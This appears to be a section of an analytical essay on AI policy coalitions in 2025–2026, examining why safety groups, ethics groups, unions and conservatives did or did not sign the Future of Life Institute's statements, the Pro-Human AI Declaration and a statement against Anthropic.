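While Congress argued over state laws, the Future of Life Institute was recruiting churches, trade unions and conservative broadcasters. According to the identity account, groups accept distant allies like these more easily than close rivals. If so, the institute should have found it harder to recruit AI ethics organisations, even for demands they shared.

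### The statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement on 22 October 2025 (Nolan 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*). The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The institute counts 134,015 signatures.

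*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names about 25 of the signatories. Some, such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, were already prominent in the safety camp. Most of the others had played no part in the dispute between the camps. They include the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, two evangelical leaders, a papal adviser, a retired admiral and Prince Harry. None of those named is a prominent AI ethics researcher. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, came closest to the ethics camp's concerns when she spoke of human rights and inequality.

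This is weak evidence of an identity penalty, because the statement contained almost nothing that ethics groups had asked for. Some groups' beliefs also gave them reasons to stay away. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), published the month before, criticises longtermism and treating superintelligence as inevitable. AlgorithmWatch could have agreed with supporters of a ban that superintelligence is not inevitable, but there is little point in banning it unless you think somebody might otherwise build it.

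### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The institute's next project is a better test because it covered more of what the ethics camp wanted. In early January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a Marriott in New Orleans. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. So nobody could decline because of who else was invited, though they could still refuse to endorse the result.

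The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which sets out 33 principles. One repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence. Others would require off-switches for powerful systems, tests of chatbots for harm to mental health, and labels on AI-generated content that people might mistake for human work. Under the principles, executives responsible for catastrophic harm could face criminal penalties.

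Several principles match demands from the ethics camp. Developers and the companies that deploy AI would be liable for harm, and people could correct or delete their data, including data in training sets. The signatories also oppose AI monopolies and undue company influence over regulation. They want companies to describe their systems' capabilities honestly, which would address the hype that Gebru and colleagues complained about in 2023. But none of the 33 principles mentions discrimination or bias.

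The preamble also condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Gebru and colleagues had accused the Future of Life Institute of sympathy with much the same vision, but the institute was now publicly campaigning against it, whatever it had thought in 2023.

The table shows the main kinds of organisation that endorsed the declaration.

| Kind of organisation | Examples |
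|---|---|
| Safety groups | Future of Life Institute, PauseAI, ControlAI, Encode, Alliance for Secure AI |
| Ethics groups, arguably | Center for AI and Digital Policy, TechEquity |
| Unions | AFL-CIO Tech Institute, American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA |
| Faith and conservative groups | Congress of Christian Leaders, Institute for Family Studies |
| Child-safety groups | Heat Initiative, Parents RISE! |
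| Consumer, economic and good-government groups | Public Citizen, Economic Security Project, Common Cause |

The full list also includes many small businesses and some duplicates, so an overlap score would mean little.

AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Leadership Conference didn't endorse the declaration. Neither did Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender or Joy Buolamwini. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of AI Now, was a prominent exception and signed as an individual.

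TechEquity and the Center for AI and Digital Policy had little to gain from endorsing a declaration that changes no law. Under the rule for signing, their endorsements suggest they hardly minded appearing beside the Future of Life Institute.

### Why the ethics institutes stayed away

The missing institutes, AI Now and Data & Society, were sometimes willing to appear beside safety groups. Both signed Demand Progress's letters with such groups in November 2025 and June 2026, and Data & Society had even signed one with the Future of Life Institute in June 2025. Steadily hardening attitudes can't explain why the two institutes signed in November, stayed away in March and signed again in June.

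The March declaration differed from the preemption letters in both convener and text. Demand Progress had no stake in the quarrel between the camps, whereas the Future of Life Institute had started much of it, which favours the identity account. But the letters defended state laws that the ethics camp valued, while the declaration called on people to support a ban on superintelligence and didn't mention discrimination.

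Disagreement about superintelligence need not have stopped anyone from signing the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which says that signatories agree only "with the spirit of" its principles. The Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for people's control over their data, attached a note saying that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work. An ethics institute could have added a similar note about superintelligence. The belief account therefore explains ethics institutes' reluctance to sign better than their complete absence.

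The distant allies may have been the main obstacle for ethics groups. An organisation that fights racial discrimination, or its members and funders, could object more strongly to Steve Bannon than to the Future of Life Institute. Humans First, which also endorsed the declaration, could prompt similar objections. Spitfire News reported that the group's organisers presented it as nonpartisan at a meeting in Manhattan, while its social media prominently featured members of Donald Trump's MAGA movement. It isn't clear from the list of endorsers which of these allies put an ethics institute off, or whether anyone had asked it to sign.

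Interests can explain the safety camp's preference for distant allies. Over the past decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Yet the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, found that the public ranked this risk lowest among its potential concerns about AI. Unions, churches and broadcasters can reach millions of people whom safety groups have struggled to persuade. A small research institute like DAIR doesn't have that reach, so the Future of Life Institute had good reason to approach the unions first even if it had nothing against DAIR.

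### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

Joining a standing organisation is a bigger commitment than endorsing a list of principles. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations on four continents and aims to make AI "safe, democratized, and fair". Its members plan to coordinate policy work, design alternative AI systems, test campaign messages, build demand for better products and work with countries other than the United States and China.

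The Future of Life Institute sits on the steering committee with Project Liberty, the philanthropic Omidyar Network, the Canadian research institute Mila and Ergo Impact. Tomicah Tillemann, who had endorsed the declaration as president of the Project Liberty Institute, became the coalition's chief executive. Members include ARI from the safety camp and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, arguably from the ethics camp. Generalists such as the Atlantic Council also joined.

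AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and AlgorithmWatch are not on the member list. The word "fair" and the promise to spread control of AI more widely should appeal to all three, and the coalition's aims don't mention superintelligence. Disagreement about extinction is therefore a weaker explanation for their absence here than it was for the October statement. But the aims are vague enough that an ethics group might doubt it would have any say over them. Joining would also take staff time, which a small institute may prefer to use for its own campaigns.

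### A lawsuit and a warning to candidates

In November 2026 four non-profits sued five companies to stop them from developing AI that could spread biological weapons and cyberattacks. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, Heat Initiative and Irreplaceable Education Fund, and the defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026).

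Only the Alliance for Secure AI is clearly an AI safety group. Public Citizen had also signed the September letter to Senate leaders, and Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online. A lawsuit needs lawyers, may last for years, can require the plaintiffs to hand over documents, and is harder to abandon quietly than a sign-on letter.

These costs show that the plaintiffs care about the outcome, but not how large an identity penalty they would bear, because none of the partners was a near rival of the Alliance for Secure AI. Three of the four had endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration eight months earlier, which may have made it easier to trust each other enough to sue together. The lawsuit is good evidence that distant allies can do more than lend their names. It would have been a much better test of the identity account if AI Now or DAIR had been a plaintiff.

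In June, technology workers and unions launched Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started with $5 million, according to Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*. Its opponents in Silicon Valley had put more than $100 million behind candidates who favoured the AI industry. By October, Guardrails Alliance was campaigning against both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts, as Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*.

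That same day, Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, attributed the demands to progressive groups. A group that makes such a threat may have to lobby the politician it threatened after the election, so it takes a greater risk than it would by signing a statement of principles.

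Interests offer a simple explanation here, at least for the unions. Their members' jobs may depend on how companies use AI, so the unions have a material reason to oppose the industry's candidates even if they don't expect a catastrophe. Support for "safety" regulation from unions and progressives therefore doesn't show that they have adopted the safety camp's beliefs.

### Two sides of the safety camp

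The superintelligence statement also divided people who agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, sorted them into two camps. Camp A expects somebody to build superintelligence anyway and wants its own company or country to build it first, and safely. Camp B, for which Tegmark was recruiting, wants nobody to race.

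He argued that the camps also differ on policy. Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments and self-regulation by companies, while camp B wants binding standards like those for new medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts have approved them.

In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Tegmark wrote that he had personally invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies to sign the 2025 statement, and none did. An employee of one leading company told him that only fear of the professional consequences had kept them from signing. Tegmark offered to let such people sign on condition that a certain number of their colleagues did too. This would reduce the risk of signing, because a company would find it harder to punish ten employees than one.

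Many readers disliked being asked to pick a side. Some worried that the question would help create the groups it described, and that people who felt attacked would defend their group instead of changing their minds. One pointed to climate change in the United States, where doubt had grown even as the evidence accumulated. Another replied that the two groups had incompatible goals, and that their earlier alliance had hidden this.

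Several people explained why they wouldn't sign. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that superintelligence has no agreed definition and that a prohibition could drive development into secrecy. He also said he knew of no OpenAI employee who had suffered for supporting SB 1047. Another reader, who had signed the 2023 statement, liked the demand for scientific consensus but objected to the demand for public support, arguing that smallpox vaccines and seat belts had once been unpopular.

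Other readers didn't fit either camp. Some wanted to fund both technical safety research and efforts to stop the race, because they couldn't tell which would succeed. One member of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, imagined an Anthropic employee who might sign the statement but reject the label, and wanted to keep cooperating with such people. Camp B is itself divided between people who would allow superintelligence once it is safe and people who would never allow it. Several readers thought this disagreement could wait, since both groups want a moratorium now. Stix and Maas recommended this kind of agreement to the safety and ethics camps.

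### The statement against Anthropic

The division became much more public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it. Its signatories say Anthropic has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests, and they conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development.

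The statement's website names 92 signatories, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the total passed 1,000 within a week. The safety camp is well represented, with Tegmark, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the leaders of PauseAI and ControlAI. But the signatories also include Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, the programmer George Hotz, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the open-source AI company Hugging Face.

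Three of the 92 have links to the ethics camp. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, has worked on algorithmic bias, and Simone Browne studies surveillance and race. Émile Torres is an affiliate of Data & Society. Torres and Gebru coined the term TESCREAL for a group of ideologies that includes longtermism and effective altruism. Torres has campaigned against these ideologies for years, so it is surprising that Torres is on the same list as Soares and Tegmark.

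None of these three had endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, although at least 24 of the other 89 had. The wording of the new statement helps explain why these three could sign it. It attributes the warnings about self-improving AI to Anthropic, so someone who doubts those warnings can still accuse the company of hypocrisy. An accelerationist can sign to oppose self-serving regulation, and an ethics researcher can sign to oppose the concentration of power. The statement also doesn't propose a law that signatories would have to endorse.

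The statement's sponsor was also easy to overlook. Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote that the Center for AI Safety had led the statement, but the centre's own *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) said only that the centre had "joined" the coalition. On the website, Hendrycks is the last of the 92 names, and only the contact addresses identify the centre as the organiser. If sponsors' names affect support as they did in Cohen's experiments, keeping the centre's name out of view was a sensible way to attract people who distrust the safety camp. It also makes their signatures weaker evidence that they were willing to follow the centre's lead.

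### Policy goals, company ties or a new identity

Differences over policy explain much of the 2025 split within the safety camp. People who declined to sign the superintelligence statement raised specific objections to its definition, its likely effects and the role it gave to public opinion. Many of the safety campaigners who signed against Anthropic had already demanded a halt to the AI race. But policy goals can't explain the coalition against Anthropic as a whole, because Verdon and PauseAI want opposite things. Satoh and colleagues would probably expect their alliance to be short, since it rests mainly on a shared opponent.

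Ties to AI companies explain some of the missing names. Unlike the 2023 statement, the 2025 one would have stopped work that the chief executives' companies were pursuing. Employees could also risk their careers by signing. Safety groups that lobby alongside Anthropic also have reason to be cautious. Encode endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration but isn't among the 92 names on the Anthropic statement, and Anthropic had supported Encode's bill SB 53 in 2025. This is only suggestive, since Encode may not have been asked to sign.

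Company ties can also be a reason to sign. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, an Anthropic competitor, and now runs another AI company. Wolf's company distributes open models that compete with Anthropic's closed ones. Either could benefit if investors trusted Anthropic less, which makes them possible bootleggers in Yandle's sense. The mathematicians and moral philosophers on the list have nothing obvious to gain.

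The choice of target supports the identity explanation. The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, yet they singled out the company closest to the safety camp in its language and concerns. This resembles the vegans' coldness towards vegetarians in the research by White and colleagues. Safety campaigners were even willing to join accelerationists, who are much further from them than Anthropic is. Tegmark had also proposed his labels a year earlier, so he did not invent them to explain the statement.

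However, Anthropic presents itself as a safety company more than its rivals do, and a charge of hypocrisy only works against someone who claims to be different. The stock-market launch also guaranteed attention and gave investors a practical reason to care. The lawsuit filed six days earlier named four other developers alongside Anthropic, so campaigners were also targeting its competitors. If OpenAI goes public while making similar claims about safety and the same people stay silent, hostility towards a near rival will become a much better explanation for the attack on Anthropic.
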